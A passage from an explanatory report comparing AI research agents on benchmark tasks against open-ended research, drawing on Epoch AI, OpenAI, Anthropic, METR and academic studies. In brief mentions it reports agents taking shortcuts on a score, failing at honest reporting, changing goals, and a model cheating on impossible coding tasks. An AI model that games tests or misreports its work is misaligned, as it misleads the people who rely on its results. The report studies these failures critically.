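People had to do much of the specification before any model could start. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, chose the 68 problems from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that each problem also needed a formal statement in Lean. Lean checks a proof only against that statement, so if the problem was mistranslated, a correct proof of the wrong claim could pass.

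Epoch AI's other collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses a custom program to check each answer. Epoch AI describes the problems and programs as labour-intensive to create, and its main cost is paying mathematicians. It relied on mathematicians' opinions to rank the problems by significance. After a program accepts an answer, a mathematician must also confirm it before Epoch AI counts it in the headline results.

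A correct result isn't necessarily new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose are also hard to check. After trying ten research-level problems set by experts, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was difficult to judge the proofs' correctness without expert review.

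A company's best results are weak evidence of how often its models succeed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten selected results on long-standing open problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at an earlier model's prices, or about $200 each. That is less than the $300 per problem on FrontierMath Erdős, where GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68. The problems and the versions of the model differ, but much of the contrast probably comes from OpenAI choosing results after seeing which attempts had worked.

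### What the laboratories say about their own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. So the definition covers research that people have already mostly specified.

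To measure how often its agents succeeded, OpenAI had another AI system classify their work sessions. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these interventions corrected a mistake and how many told the agent something about the goal. The success rates also include only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could determine, which probably leaves out much of the least clearly defined work.

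OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of research activity, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is consistent with people doing most of the planning, but the amount of text is a poor measure of a decision's importance. An agent could choose a research direction in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to pursue it.

Anthropic's evidence about its own research has a similar weakness. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company cites Claude's rising success rate in "open-ended" coding sessions, as judged by a language model. Neither company's figures come from an independent evaluator.

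### Comparing research with and without a metric

The table compares these studies with the two Anthropic experiments in which agents had a score to improve.

| Study | Who set the criterion | What could be checked | Result | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Researchers, as one score | Predictions against hidden labels | 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two researchers | Shortcuts, and no clear gain in a production test |
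| Chen and colleagues | Researchers, as several benchmarks | Scores, a hidden test and audits | Progress on all ten alignment failures | Some loss of general ability |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | A mathematician, as formal statements | Every step of a proof | 3% for GPT-6 Astra | Most problems unsolved within the budget |
| METR | Software projects, as tests | Whether code passes the tests | Maintainers would reject about half of the passing changes | Code quality, and some basic functions |
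| Lee and colleagues | Scientists, as written conditions | Each condition, using an AI judge | None of 135 submissions valid | Honest reporting, records, methods and analysis |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Conference standards, as experts apply them | Expert opinion of the finished paper | Both papers rejected | Choice of evidence, and changes of goal |
| Fujimura | The agent, within a broad area | Whether others can recompute the results | Five papers at or near workshop level | Unclear, since the reviewers were AI systems |

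Agents look much better in the first two studies, but those studies made success easier in other ways. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of methods, which can make up for poor judgement, while the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to produce one paper in six days.

The standards for success also differ. Chen and colleagues' method for sycophancy closed 26% of the gap, which counts as progress on a benchmark, but a research paper that gets a quarter of the way to an answer may be rejected. Lee and colleagues were stricter still, because their headline result gives no credit for meeting most but not all of the conditions.

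Differences between models matter in some comparisons. For example, METR's models are much older than GPT-6 Astra. But Chen et al. and Kirgis et al. both used Claude Opus 4.8, so a newer model can't explain why agents did better with benchmarks than with open questions.

None of these studies separates the effect of how the goal was specified from the effect of the agents' ability. METR comes close to isolating what a test leaves out, because it had the same code judged in two ways, but it did not vary what the agents knew about the maintainers' standard. The test of Claude Opus 4.7 on impossible coding tasks did vary the instructions, and the model cheated much less when told not to. That result shows only how omitting one sentence affects one kind of behaviour, in tasks far simpler than a research project.

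A better experiment would give the same agent the same question and budget in every run, and vary only the instructions and feedback. The TabPFN question would suit this well. In some runs the agent could receive only the question, in others it could also receive a written definition of a good detector, and in a third group it could receive that definition plus a program that scores each attempt on hidden data. The third group is necessary because a metric both defines the aim and provides quick feedback, and either could improve the result. Experts would then grade all the papers without knowing which instructions the agent had received.
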